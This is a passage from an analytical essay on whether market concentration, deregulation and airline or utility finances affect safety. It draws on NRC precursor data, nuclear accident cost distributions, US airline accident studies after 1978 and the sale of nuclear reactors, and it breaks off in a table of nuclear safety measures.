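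The NRC's precursor programme tries to measure how close each event came to disaster, using a procedure described in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Staff read the event reports that plant operators must file and screen out the minor events. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that it would have led to reactor core damage. For faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Most events with a result of at least one in a million count as precursors, though some sudden events must meet a higher threshold. Staff call a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

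In July 2024, for example, one of the South Texas reactors lost its outside power and shut down automatically, and its backup generators started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at four in a million.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, make up less than 3 percent of the count but about 65 percent of the calculated risk.

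Hunter finds no significant trend in the rate of precursors and takes this as evidence that safety management at the plants is working. The lack of a significant trend is weak evidence because there were so few events. If the first five years had 37 precursors, the number in the next five would have to rise by about 77 percent for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

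Precursor counts also depend on reporting and inspection. An inspection finding revealed one of the ten precursors in 2024, a generator failure at the Waterford plant for which the operator had filed no event report. Inspection findings account for about half of the precursors over the decade. The calculated probabilities are also limited, because a plant model can leave out the sequence of failures that eventually causes an accident.

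### When one event outweighs the rest

Even a complete count of accidents can mislead if a few of them do most of the damage. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents and incidents since 1946, including evacuation, clean-up and $6 million for each death. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they estimate that the chance of a cost above *x* is roughly

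P(cost > x) = ($20 million / x)^0.55

This is a Pareto distribution. It implies that 28 percent of these accidents cost more than $200 million, 8 percent more than $2 billion and 2 percent more than $20 billion. Accidents that cost ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer, so the largest accidents largely determine the average cost.

In this model, the average cost is infinite unless the severity of accidents has a limit. If nothing worse than Fukushima were possible, the average would be about $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. Estimating that average to within 20 percent would take about 2,700 years of records. If accidents ten times as costly as Fukushima were possible, the average would be about $5.5 billion a year.

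The researchers also found that the pattern changed around 1980, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, and the rate of accidents per reactor fell over the following years. Yet extreme costs became more likely relative to ordinary ones. Someone who looked only at the number of accidents or the typical cost would have seen only improvement. Better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in the median. But Wheatley and colleagues also raise the possibility that better control prevented small failures but led to larger ones. If so, counts of small events would be a poor guide to the risk of disasters.

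They call the largest accidents "dragon kings", meaning events that run out of control and don't follow the pattern of smaller ones. Only 15 accidents had radiation releases large enough for their analysis, and four of those stand clearly apart from the rest. The evidence from costs is weaker, with *p*-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are outliers, although its tests have less power when they cover only the top 20 events. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, find a similar pattern among precursors, but they calculate the severity of precursors with their own plant models, so the result depends partly on those models.

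Wheatley and colleagues set out several objections from nuclear specialists. Plant operators usually estimate risk by adding up the probabilities of possible failure sequences, and their estimates imply far fewer accidents than the historical record does. The specialists reply that many of these estimates cover only normal operation or faults inside the plant, so the two figures aren't comparable. They also argue that the industry learns from each accident, so old accidents are a poor guide to current plants. After Three Mile Island, for instance, operators introduced control-room simulators for individual plants and new emergency instructions.

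Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers successfully price the risks of firms that learn and change. They also find that accident costs in the 1980s and after 1990 follow similar distributions. But that comparison covers 59 accidents and would detect a change in ordinary accidents much more easily than a change in the few worst ones.

Their forecasts have also changed. In 2015 they gave a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while acknowledging "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Their 2016 paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, draws on 216 events and puts the period at 60 to 150 years.

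They suggest that future research could compare accidents under monopoly or state ownership with those in restructured markets. A comparison of total damage would probably make the group that included Fukushima look more dangerous, whether or not its market structure contributed to the accident.

### Questions to ask about a claim

Anyone who claims that an industry's structure made it safe should be able to answer these questions:

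- How many separate changes in structure does the evidence cover, and what happened over the same years in places where structure didn't change?
- Why did concentration change? A merger, a rival's bankruptcy and the growth of a better-run firm can produce the same HHI.
- How many accidents were there? If the study found no effect, how large an effect could it have detected?
- If there were no accidents at all, what is three divided by the number of flights, reactor-years or other trials?
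- If the study counts incidents or violations, did the people who report or inspect them change their methods at about the same time?
- Does "safer" mean fewer accidents, milder ones or less total damage?
- Would the conclusion survive if the worst accident on record had happened to a firm in the other group?

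## Accident rates before and after transport deregulation

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between US states, which routes they served and what fares they charged. It confined some airlines to a single state and others to charter flights. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls over about five years. Airlines could then choose their own fares and routes, and new companies could start interstate services. Between 1978 and 1985 the number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 to 148, according to Moses and Savage, though many soon merged.

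The Act left safety regulation in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified airlines, pilots and aircraft, set training and maintenance rules, and carried out inspections. But critics expected safety to suffer. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) quotes one of them, Thayer, who argued that competition makes companies "cheat and cut corners in ways that are dangerous to their customers".

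### The long-run trend

Large US airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, as Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports in a review of the early research. But accident rates had already been falling for decades. In her 1987 paper, Rose allowed for this with an equation of the form

ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁ × time + B₂ × deregulation

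The logarithm makes the trend a steady percentage fall. The deregulation variable is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on, so B₂ measures how far the accident rate moved from its trend after deregulation. In the data for 1955 to 1986, the trend was a fall of 6.4 percent a year, enough to account for most of the 54 percent. Accident rates after 1978 were a little below the trend, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a 1991 review, Rose added data up to 1990 and again found no break, although accident rates in the last four years were slightly above the trend.

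Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated this kind of regression with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion. He then fitted a trend to the years 1960 to 1978 only and extended it to 1996. Accidents per departure had stopped falling around 1980, and by 1996 the rate was well above the extended line. The choice of starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. Accidents per departure fell by only 0.4 percent a year in the 1950s, compared with 5.6 percent in the 1960s and 8.2 percent in the 1970s, so a trend that starts in 1960 is steeper than one that starts in 1955.

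Passenger deaths per mile followed the earlier trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. They stayed on trend partly because the average journey had grown by 20 percent since 1978. Most of the risk comes at take-off and landing, so a longer journey spreads it over more miles.

Savage thinks accident rates levelled off because technology stopped advancing. In 1996 airlines were still flying many of the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980, under much the same air traffic control system. Deregulation could be responsible only if it had held back better technology, which he thinks unlikely. The aircraft were good and fuel was getting cheaper, so airlines would probably have kept them under regulation too. This is plausible, but no regulated US airlines remained for comparison. The finding that deregulation did not change the trend in accident rates therefore depends on assuming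 that the rapid progress of the 1960s and 1970s would have slowed anyway.

### What caused the accidents

If airlines had skimped on maintenance, accidents caused by equipment failure should have become more common relative to other accidents. Oster and Zorn (1987) tested this in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* by sorting accidents by their main contributing factor. The table gives their accident rates per million departures for established airlines.

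| Main factor | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft nearby | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

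Accidents caused by equipment failure fell the most, the opposite of what the critics feared. This is better evidence than the overall trend, because anything that made all flying safer would have reduced accidents of every kind. But better aircraft design would have reduced equipment failures in particular, and Oster and Zorn did not try to identify failures caused by poor maintenance. They also put nine recent accidents under "other" because investigators had not yet published findings, which makes the declines in the other categories look somewhat larger.

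According to Rose, Kennet studied maintenance directly by following the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, engines went longer between visits to the maintenance shop but were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may have stopped doing maintenance that achieved little. But with only 42 engines, Kennet could have missed a modest rise in shutdowns.

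Pilots were less reassuring in a 1986 survey by their union, which Savage warns was not an unbiased source. Half said that deregulation had greatly affected safety. Ten percent said their airline frequently pressed them to fly aircraft with more broken equipment than the rules allowed, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. Savage suggests that the survey and the accident figures could both be right if safety depends partly on past investment. An airline that has trained its staff well and bought new aircraft can cut back for a while before accidents increase. A large delayed effect looks unlikely, however, because accident rates had levelled off but not risen sharply by 1996.

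### New airlines

The most worrying evidence concerns the airlines that deregulation allowed into the market. In 1989 Barnett and Higgins published *Airline Safety*, a sequel to Barnett's 1979 study. It measures a passenger's risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight, so a crash that kills half the passengers counts half as much as one that kills them all. According to Rose's account of their figures, this risk on US domestic jets fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. On established airlines it fell to 1 in 11.8 million, but on new entrants it was 1 in 870,000. These figures imply that new entrants operated about 5 percent of flights and accounted for about 40 percent of the risk.

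Only three of the 19 entrants had a fatal accident, and each had just one. An earlier version of the data, in Higgins's 1987 master's thesis, also titled *Airline Safety*, shows how much depends on them. It covers 17 entrants. Air Florida's crash in Washington in 1982 killed 70 of 74 passengers, a World Airways accident in the same year killed 2 of 196, and a Midwest Express crash in 1985 killed all 31. The risk per flight is therefore

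(70/74 + 2/196 + 31/31) / 1,672,426 = about 1 in 855,000

Two airlines accounted for almost all of the entrants' poor safety record, while People Express made more than 500,000 flights without a death. Higgins calculates that if entrants had been as safe as established airlines, they would have had only about a 1 percent chance of a record this bad. So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The entrants had the equivalent of two major crashes, compared with the 0.158 she would have expected at the established airlines' rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for their risk runs from about 1.5 to 46 times that of established airlines.

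The result also depends on which airlines count as new. Oster and Zorn include companies such as Southwest, which had flown within one state for years before 1978. Their group also had three fatal accidents, but over about 3.3 million departures. The group's overall accident rate was 3.31 per million departures, compared with 2.38 for the large established airlines known as trunks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other researchers whom Rose reviews found either no difference in total accidents or a lower rate among entrants, perhaps because regulators watched newly certified airlines more closely.

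Savage returned to the question with data for 1991 to 1995, when another group of new airlines had appeared, including ValuJet, which had a fatal crash in 1996. Entrants had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.05 at established airlines, though their pilots broke fewer flying rules. He did not adjust for differences in routes or aircraft. Assuming that entrants were 50 percent more dangerous, he estimates that they caused 1.3 extra deaths a year:

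0.145 million departures × 17.7 deaths per million × 0.5 = 1.3

If their risk had been twelve times that of established airlines, as Barnett and Higgins found for the earlier group, the same calculation would give 28.

### Smaller aircraft and fewer car journeys

After deregulation, large airlines no longer had to serve small towns at a loss, so commuter airlines with small, mostly propeller-driven aircraft took over many of these routes. Between 1979 and 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for trunk airlines.

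That comparison overstates the extra risk. The 20 largest commuter airlines provided most of the replacement flights, and they had only 0.67 deaths per million boardings. They also flew more directly. On 60 routes that Oster and Zorn examined, the average number of intermediate stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Counting every take-off, the risk per million trips was

- trunk airline: 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60
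- large commuter airline: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87

A passenger who had to switch from a jet to a commuter airline therefore faced about 45 percent more risk, rather than over three times as much. Commuter airlines also flew these routes more than twice as often, which attracted people who would have driven. Driving would have killed between 1.9 and 2.3 people per million trips. On these figures, the change saved lives overall if at least one passenger switched from driving for every four who switched from jets.

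Lower fares led some people to fly instead of drive, but estimates of how many differ widely. McKenzie and Warner put the nationwide reduction in driving at 43 billion car miles a year, or nearly 4 percent, which would have prevented about 1,700 road deaths annually. Rose doubts this estimate because it implies that most of the growth in flying came from former drivers. With two people in each car, the reduction would amount to 86 billion passenger-miles, while total airline traffic grew by only about 140 billion between 1975 and 1985. Moses and Savage point out that the estimate rests on a variable that marks the years after deregulation, so it may also reflect the effects of the 1970s oil shocks. Rose notes that even a fifth of the estimated reduction in road deaths would exceed the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

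Bylow and Savage avoided relying on such a variable. They estimated that deregulation had lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased departures by 6.7 percent, then used a model of travel between cities to predict how many people would stop driving. They also allowed for airline passengers tending to be safer drivers than average. Their estimate was 200 to 300 fewer road deaths a year. Savage compares this with 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in aviation, from new entrants, financially weak airlines and the switch to commuter flights.

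The total would still favour deregulation even if the estimate for new entrants were far too low. But this benefit came from cheaper tickets and more frequent flights, so it doesn't show whether competition made airlines more careful.

Deregulation also led airlines to route more passengers through hub airports. The share of trips with a change of plane increased from 27.3 percent in 1978 to 32.8 percent in 1990. Rose calculates that the fall in accidents is 52 percent rather than 54 percent after allowing for the extra flights.

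### What the comparison cannot separate

Other things besides technology also changed after 1978. In 1981 the government dismissed most air traffic controllers after an illegal strike. Deregulation itself brought price competition and inexperienced airlines at the same time, and the number of airlines rose and then fell. Comparing accident rates before and after deregulation therefore cannot isolate the effect of concentration.

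Other transport reforms pose similar problems. Congress loosened economic controls on trucking and freight railways in 1980, shortly before a deep recession reduced traffic. Trucks also share the road with cars, so their accident rates depend partly on other people's driving. When Britain privatised its railways in the mid-1990s, it also separated managing the track from running the trains, so a later change in accident rates could not by itself show which reform was responsible.

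Moses and Savage treat safety as the product of firms' economic incentives, government oversight, and shared infrastructure such as airports and air traffic control. Deregulation changed the incentives, but the FAA's rules still limited how far an airline could cut back on safety. The accident record is therefore evidence about price competition under safety regulation, and cannot show what airlines would have done without those rules.

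The rules stayed in place, but enforcement weakened. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and an FAA official admitted that routine inspections "were mostly left undone" while staff dealt with certification. The agency began to tighten enforcement again in 1984 with a series of major audits. Accident rates showed no sign of harm in the meantime, though official investigations partly blamed poor FAA oversight for the Air Florida crash and several commuter accidents in 1985. If accidents had increased, researchers would have struggled to tell whether competition or the shortage of inspectors was the cause.

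In 1978 the FAA tightened its safety rules for commuter airlines, covering pilot qualifications, training and maintenance. Deaths per million boardings on these airlines then fell from 2.65 in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. At the 20 largest, many of which probably met the new standards already, the rate hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. At the smallest it fell from 13.32 to 4.08. Oster and Zorn credit the new rules for most of the improvement at smaller airlines, while Savage gives more weight to the replacement of piston engines by more reliable turboprops. If Oster and Zorn are right, it would be a mistake to credit economic deregulation on the basis of a simple before-and-after comparison. Under Savage's explanation, deregulation deserves some of the credit, because commuter airlines bought larger turboprops to carry the extra traffic that followed.

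## Profits, concentration and accident rates across firms

Comparing airlines with one another avoids some of the difficulty with before-and-after comparisons, because in any year some airlines make money and others lose it under the same safety rules. However, most such studies measure profits rather than concentration.

### Profits and accidents at US airlines

Rose's 1990 study of 35 large US airlines relates each airline's accidents in one year to its operating margin in the year before. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. An airline with revenue of $100 million and operating costs of $95 million has a margin of 5 percent. The model is

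expected accidents = flights × exp(constant for the year + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include average flight length, the share of flights that are international, the airline's accumulated experience and whether it is based in Alaska. Airlines based there had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere. Rose uses the previous year's margin because accidents can themselves reduce profits.

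Rose estimates *b* at −0.969. If an airline's margin rises by 5 percentage points, say from 5 to 10 percent, its expected accident rate is multiplied by exp(−0.969 × 0.05) = 0.953, so it falls by about 5 percent. In a 1991 review, Rose puts the corresponding fall in fatal accidents at more than 15 percent. Both figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for all accidents runs from a fall of about 10 percent to a rise of 0.4 percent. The estimate for fatal accidents is statistically significant, but it is based on only about 120 accidents, compared with about 980 for the estimate covering all accidents.

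Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, without either causing the other. To test this, Rose gives each airline its own constant, which compares an airline's good years with its own bad years. The estimated link between profits and accidents becomes stronger and more precise. Lasting differences in management therefore don't explain the link, but temporary changes could. For example, an airline that expands into unfamiliar routes might lose money in the first year and have more accidents in the second.

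The link also varies with airline size. The table shows the changes associated with a 5-point rise in margin, calculated from Rose's estimates, which include a constant for each airline. The incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

| Average flights per year | Change in accidents | 95% confidence interval | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 (15 airlines) | −13% | −21% to −5% | −19% |
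| 75,000 to 225,000 (14 airlines) | −9% | −14% to −3% | −13% |
| Over 225,000 (6 airlines) | −3% | −9% to +2% | +4% |

The largest group consisted of American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir. Rose suggests that such airlines can borrow more easily in bad years, that the public knows more about their safety, or that the FAA supervises them more closely. Rose lacked reliable financial data on commuter airlines, so even the "small" airlines in the study were bigger than most in the industry.

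In the accident data, the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. In the incident data they are statistically significant, but differences in reporting may distort them. Profitable large airlines may simply report more of their incidents. If struggling small airlines report fewer of theirs, the true link between profits and incidents at small airlines is stronger than the table shows. Rose's standard errors for incidents also look too small. The three estimates for interest coverage (earnings relative to interest payments) each look highly significant, yet a joint test can't rule out that all three are zero.

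Safety may depend on an airline's experience as well as its finances. In the model for fatal accidents, each additional billion miles an airline has flown is associated with a fatal accident rate about 22 percent lower, though experience has no clear effect on the total accident rate. Mergers might therefore improve safety by letting airlines pool what they have learned. Rose's study doesn't test this, because it measures a merged airline's past experience using only the larger partner's record.

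### Conflicting results

An earlier study, Golbe (1986), looked at 11 large US airlines in the 1960s and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rose points out that the sample was small and contained only the biggest airlines, for which her own results are also unclear. Evans (1989) examined about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and found that profits had almost the same effect on total accidents as Rose did. But he used profits from the same year as the accidents, so part of the effect may be due to accidents lowering profits.

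Later studies mostly agree with Rose. The literature review in *Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, reports that Dionne and colleagues (1997) and a 2020 study of accidents between 1990 and 2009 both found fewer accidents at airlines with better financial performance. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reports that Noronha and Singal (2004) reached a similar conclusion using bond ratings. Noronha and Singal suggest that the results for profits are mixed partly because an airline can raise its short-run profits by spending less on safety. A bond rating should be less sensitive to this, since it reflects whether the airline can repay its debts over many years.

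Money is only one influence on safety. Khadivar and colleagues studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found, after controlling for financial health, more accidents at airlines whose directors were busier or less qualified. Airlines with longer-serving chief executives had fewer accidents, as did those based in countries with stronger law enforcement.

Madsen (2013) disagrees with Rose about the shape of the relationship between profits and accidents. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents. According to BYU, his university, airlines were most at risk when they were close to their profit goals. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's performance differed from its goal, in either direction. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

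Suppose an airline's profits rise from 20 percent below its goal to exactly the goal. If the 7 percent reductions compound, its accident risk rises by about 16 percent (1/0.93² = 1.156). If its profits then rise to 20 percent above the goal, the risk falls back to its original level. A study that fits a straight line to such data could find that higher profits make airlines safer, more dangerous or neither, depending on which airlines are in the sample. This might explain some of the disagreement in earlier research.

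Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. Managers have no need to save money on safety when profits are well above the goal, and a small saving presumably wouldn't be enough to reach it when profits are far below.

Madsen's result seems to contradict the reputation and limited-liability models, which predict that airlines near bankruptcy will take more risks. But Madsen measures how far an airline is from its own profit goal, while Rose measures its profit margin. An airline that has lost money for several years may have low goals and be close to meeting them, in which case it would have a high accident risk according to both studies. An airline whose profits have just collapsed should be more dangerous according to Rose but safer according to Madsen.

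### Studies of concentration itself

Stamolampros compares months rather than airlines. The study relates the number of accidents and serious incidents that large US airlines had each month to the national HHI for domestic flights and to fuel prices, interest rates and other economic conditions. The airlines had 1,628 accidents and serious incidents between June 1990 and December 2014, with a median of 5 a month.

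In the main model, a month in which the HHI rises by 1 percent has about 2.8 percent fewer accidents. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.6 percent fewer to 0.1 percent more, so the result is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. Two other versions of the model also give negative estimates, but neither is significant at the 10 percent level.

A bigger weakness is that the model compares the change in concentration with accidents in the same month. If a merger gave airlines more money for training or newer aircraft, the benefits would take much longer to appear. Stamolampros lags fuel prices by three months but does not lag the HHI. A merger would also cause a jump in the HHI in only one month, while most of the other monthly changes probably come from holidays and seasonal timetables.

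The fuel price result may be better evidence of how financial pressure affects safety, because more expensive fuel shrinks airlines' margins without changing their rivals. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices is associated with about 8 percent more accidents three months later. Inspectors also found more violations of workplace health and safety rules at airlines after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were economising on safety. But these rules protect employees rather than flights, and the link between fuel prices and accidents is significant only with a three-month delay.

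Sleiman's dissertation on injuries in airline accidents reports a much larger effect of concentration, too large to be plausible. It covers 850 accidents and incidents during a period when the national HHI stayed between about 720 and 1,250. In one version of the model, a fall of 147 points in the HHI multiplies the expected number of people hurt per event by 5.6. From the average HHI, that is like going from 11 equal-sized airlines to 13. Across the full range of the HHI, the same estimate implies a nearly 500-fold difference in the number hurt per event. When Sleiman instead measures competition by the market share of airlines outside the top eight, a typical increase raises injuries by only 45 to 47 percent.

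These results probably depend on a few disasters. One event accounts for 265 of the roughly 1,180 people hurt, and nearly all the deaths occurred in the 19 events that destroyed an aircraft. Sleiman's model has a constant for each year, so it compares months within the same year. Chance largely determines whether a disaster happens in a month when the HHI is slightly above or below that year's average.

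Both studies rely on a single national HHI and neither uses an instrumental variable, so they are weak evidence either way about whether concentration makes flying safer.

### What a crash costs

The fall in an airline's share price after a crash is one measure of what the crash costs the airline. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) measured it for 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, and Stamolampros reports that they found an average loss of about 1 percent of the airline's equity. For the 62 accidents with passengers on board, Rose reports a loss of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

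Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated crashes that involved pilot error from those in which the airline was not at fault. After the 34 pilot-error crashes, the airlines' share prices fell by 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. Higher insurance premiums account for a third to a half of this loss. After the 22 other crashes, the fall was about half as large. Mitchell and Maloney conclude that investors punish only airlines that are to blame, but Rose notes that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ.

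These losses are small when spread over all of an airline's flights. In the early 1980s, airlines had about 3 accidents per million flights. If one in eight was fatal, as in Rose's full sample, they had about 0.37 fatal accidents per million flights. At a cost to shareholders of $12 million to $31 million each, the expected loss is about $4 to $12 per flight, so halving the risk would be worth only $2 to $6 per flight.

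Airlines' full incentive to avoid crashes is larger, because they also pay for crash risk through their ordinary insurance premiums. Investors may learn little from a single crash, since even a careful airline will occasionally have one. A small fall in the share price therefore doesn't show that investors and passengers would forgive an airline they found to be careless.

Passengers may react more strongly to crashes when airlines compete. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes had almost no effect on an airline's traffic before deregulation. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost an estimated 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over the following four months. This would fit the theory that reputation works better when customers have alternatives, but the estimate is only marginally significant, and there is little evidence that rivals gained passengers.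 The estimate also implies that each crash cost the airline over $100 million in revenue, far more than the fall in share prices suggests.

Regulators can impose much larger losses. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of its market value in four days, and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of passengers who booked in the next two weeks avoided the aircraft, but most of this effect disappeared within eight weeks. McDonnell Douglas's share price moved roughly in line with the market. Rose therefore thinks the large losses in 1979 may reflect the FAA's actions rather than damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

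### From concentration to safety spending

Concentration can make flying safer through profits only if it raises airlines' margins and airlines spend some of the extra money on safety. Rose's 1990 study tests neither condition. She says its results are not an argument for or against deregulation, because such an argument would require knowing how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines had previously provided too much or too little safety.

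*The invisible costs of competition*, a preliminary paper by Dao, examines how competition affected US airlines' spending from 1993 to 2018. It first estimates how readily each airline's passengers would leave if it raised fares, then uses the arrival of low-fare airlines with nonstop flights as an instrument for competition. When competition increased, airlines spent less on food and on other operating costs such as entertainment and ground services, but their maintenance spending did not change significantly.

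This is some evidence against the claim that competition makes airlines skimp on maintenance. Dao suggests that airlines fear the consequences of an accident and that strict government rules leave them little room to cut. But the estimate could have missed a modest reduction, and maintenance is only one part of safety. The instrument would also be unreliable if low-fare airlines chose to enter markets where existing airlines had high costs, because their entry would then be related to those costs for reasons other than competition.

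Even if airlines spent higher profits on safety, a merger might not raise profits by much. Suppose an airline has revenue of 100 and costs of 95, and it earns a tenth of its revenue on routes where it competes with its merger partner. Suppose also that the merger raises fares on those routes by 5 percent, which is within the range that the strongest fare studies found. If nothing else changes, the airline's revenue rises to 100.5 and its margin rises from 5 percent to about 5.5 percent. By Rose's average estimate, accidents would then fall by about 0.5 percent. Cost savings from the merger could raise the margin further, but those would come from greater efficiency rather than weaker competition. The merged airline would also probably be large, and Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines.

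Regulators could use the link between finances and safety more directly. Rose suggests that the FAA could use it to decide where to focus inspections. Stamolampros recommends stricter checks when fuel prices rise, and proposes requiring airlines to insure against part of the increase. None of these measures would require passengers to pay higher fares to a dominant airline.

Evidence from outside aviation also suggests that a firm's finances affect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that workplace injury rates in US companies rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and declined when cash flow improved. Their results concern how much money companies had available, not how many rivals they faced.

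Boomhower (2019) studied a change in Texas rules that required oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of environmental damage, which made that cost harder to escape through bankruptcy. Some small producers left the industry, larger firms with better environmental records took over much of their production, and environmental outcomes improved. The remaining producers gained little power over prices, because oil sells on a world market. The bonding rule caused both the shift to larger firms and the environmental improvement, by making firms bear more of the cost of the damage they caused and by removing some of those that couldn't.

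## Safety at US nuclear plants after sale and consolidation

The airline studies relied on existing differences between companies, mostly in profit. The US nuclear industry comes closer to an experiment. Between 1999 and 2007, nearly half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices, while the rest stayed with price-regulated utilities. Both groups had the same safety regulator. A reactor accident can also do great harm to people other than the company's workers and customers, which an airline accident usually can't.

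### What the sales changed

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every US power reactor, and few owned more than two. State commissions set electricity prices to cover a utility's operating costs plus a return on its investment. If a reactor broke down, the utility used power stations that cost more to run, and the commission usually let it charge customers for the difference. Commissions could refuse, but they struggled to tell bad management from bad luck and didn't want to seem to be pressing utilities to compromise safety.

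Many states then opened electricity generation to competition and pressed utilities to sell their power stations. Independent producers acquired 48 of the 103 reactors, 36 of them by November 2002. Some of these companies built up fleets of reactors, and the three largest came to control a third of US nuclear capacity (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, 2012). The average reactor shared its operator with fewer than three others before the sales and with more than six by 2009 (Davis and Wolfram, 2011 draft).

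The sales therefore changed the pricing rule, the owner and often the size of the fleet. Only the growth in fleet size is a form of concentration, and it means that one company owns many plants, not that it controls a market. Reactors supplied about a fifth of US electricity, so a company with a ninth of nuclear output produced only about 2 percent of the total. A single reactor also gives its owner little market power. It is cheap to run and slow to adjust, so the owner runs it at full power whatever rivals do.

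### Output and who gets the credit

Davis and Wolfram compared sold and unsold reactors month by month from 1970 to 2009, with a difference-in-differences equation of this form:

output as % of design capacity = reactor's constant + constant for the month + *b* × (1 if sold, 0 if not) + effect of age + unexplained remainder

The estimate of *b* is about 10 percentage points, worth $2.5 billion a year at average wholesale prices. Most of the gain came from shorter outages. In daily data from 1999 onwards, sold reactors ran for 13 or 14 more days a year than they otherwise would have, which cut their time out of service by about a third. They did not run at higher power than other reactors while operating.

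Buyers might have chosen reactors that were about to improve anyway. The sold reactors had lagged behind the rest, and seven of the ten reactors that stood idle for a year or more between 1996 and 1998 were later sold. But Davis and Wolfram point out that states, not buyers, largely decided which reactors to sell. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors were sold or none were. The estimated gain in output barely changes when they exclude Michigan, California, or the Northeast, which had more than half of the sold reactors. It shrinks when they exclude the long outages but remains large and statistically significant. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and also found that the sales raised output.

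Consolidation explains little of the gain. Each additional reactor under the same operator is associated with about 0.48 points more output. The average operator gained three or four reactors, which implies an increase of 1.5 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the sale itself. The consolidation estimate isn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but it is significant among reactors that were never sold. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because a reactor refuels only about every eighteen months. A utility with one reactor may rely on contractors for the job, while a fleet owner can employ specialists and send them from plant to plant.

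Competition in wholesale electricity markets may not have mattered much by itself. Berthelemy and Söderberg's *Measuring the effect of government interventions* uses yearly data from 1994 to 2011 to separate the effect of creating these markets from the effect of selling reactors. Reactors were unavailable substantially less often after they were sold, but the markets alone had no significant effect. A utility that kept its reactor could presumably still pass the cost of outages on to its customers.

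None of this shows that the plants were safe. Shorter outages could result from better planning or from hurried maintenance. Employment fell by 18 percent at the six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 utility plants. Both the shorter outages and the larger staff reductions could be signs that the new owners were cutting corners.

### Measures of safety

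Hausman (2014) used the same kind of comparison to test that fear in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, estimating the national trend from reactors that stayed with utilities and adjusting for differences in technology and size. Hausman finds that safety improved on four main measures after the sales.

| Measure | What it records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction | Minor and serious events count the same |
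| Fires | Fires at the plant | The count depends partly on what operators report |
| Escalated enforcement | The regulator's action on more serious violations | The count depends on how strict inspectors are |
| Radiation exposure | The dose that employees receive | Much of it comes during maintenance, so shorter outages can reduce it |

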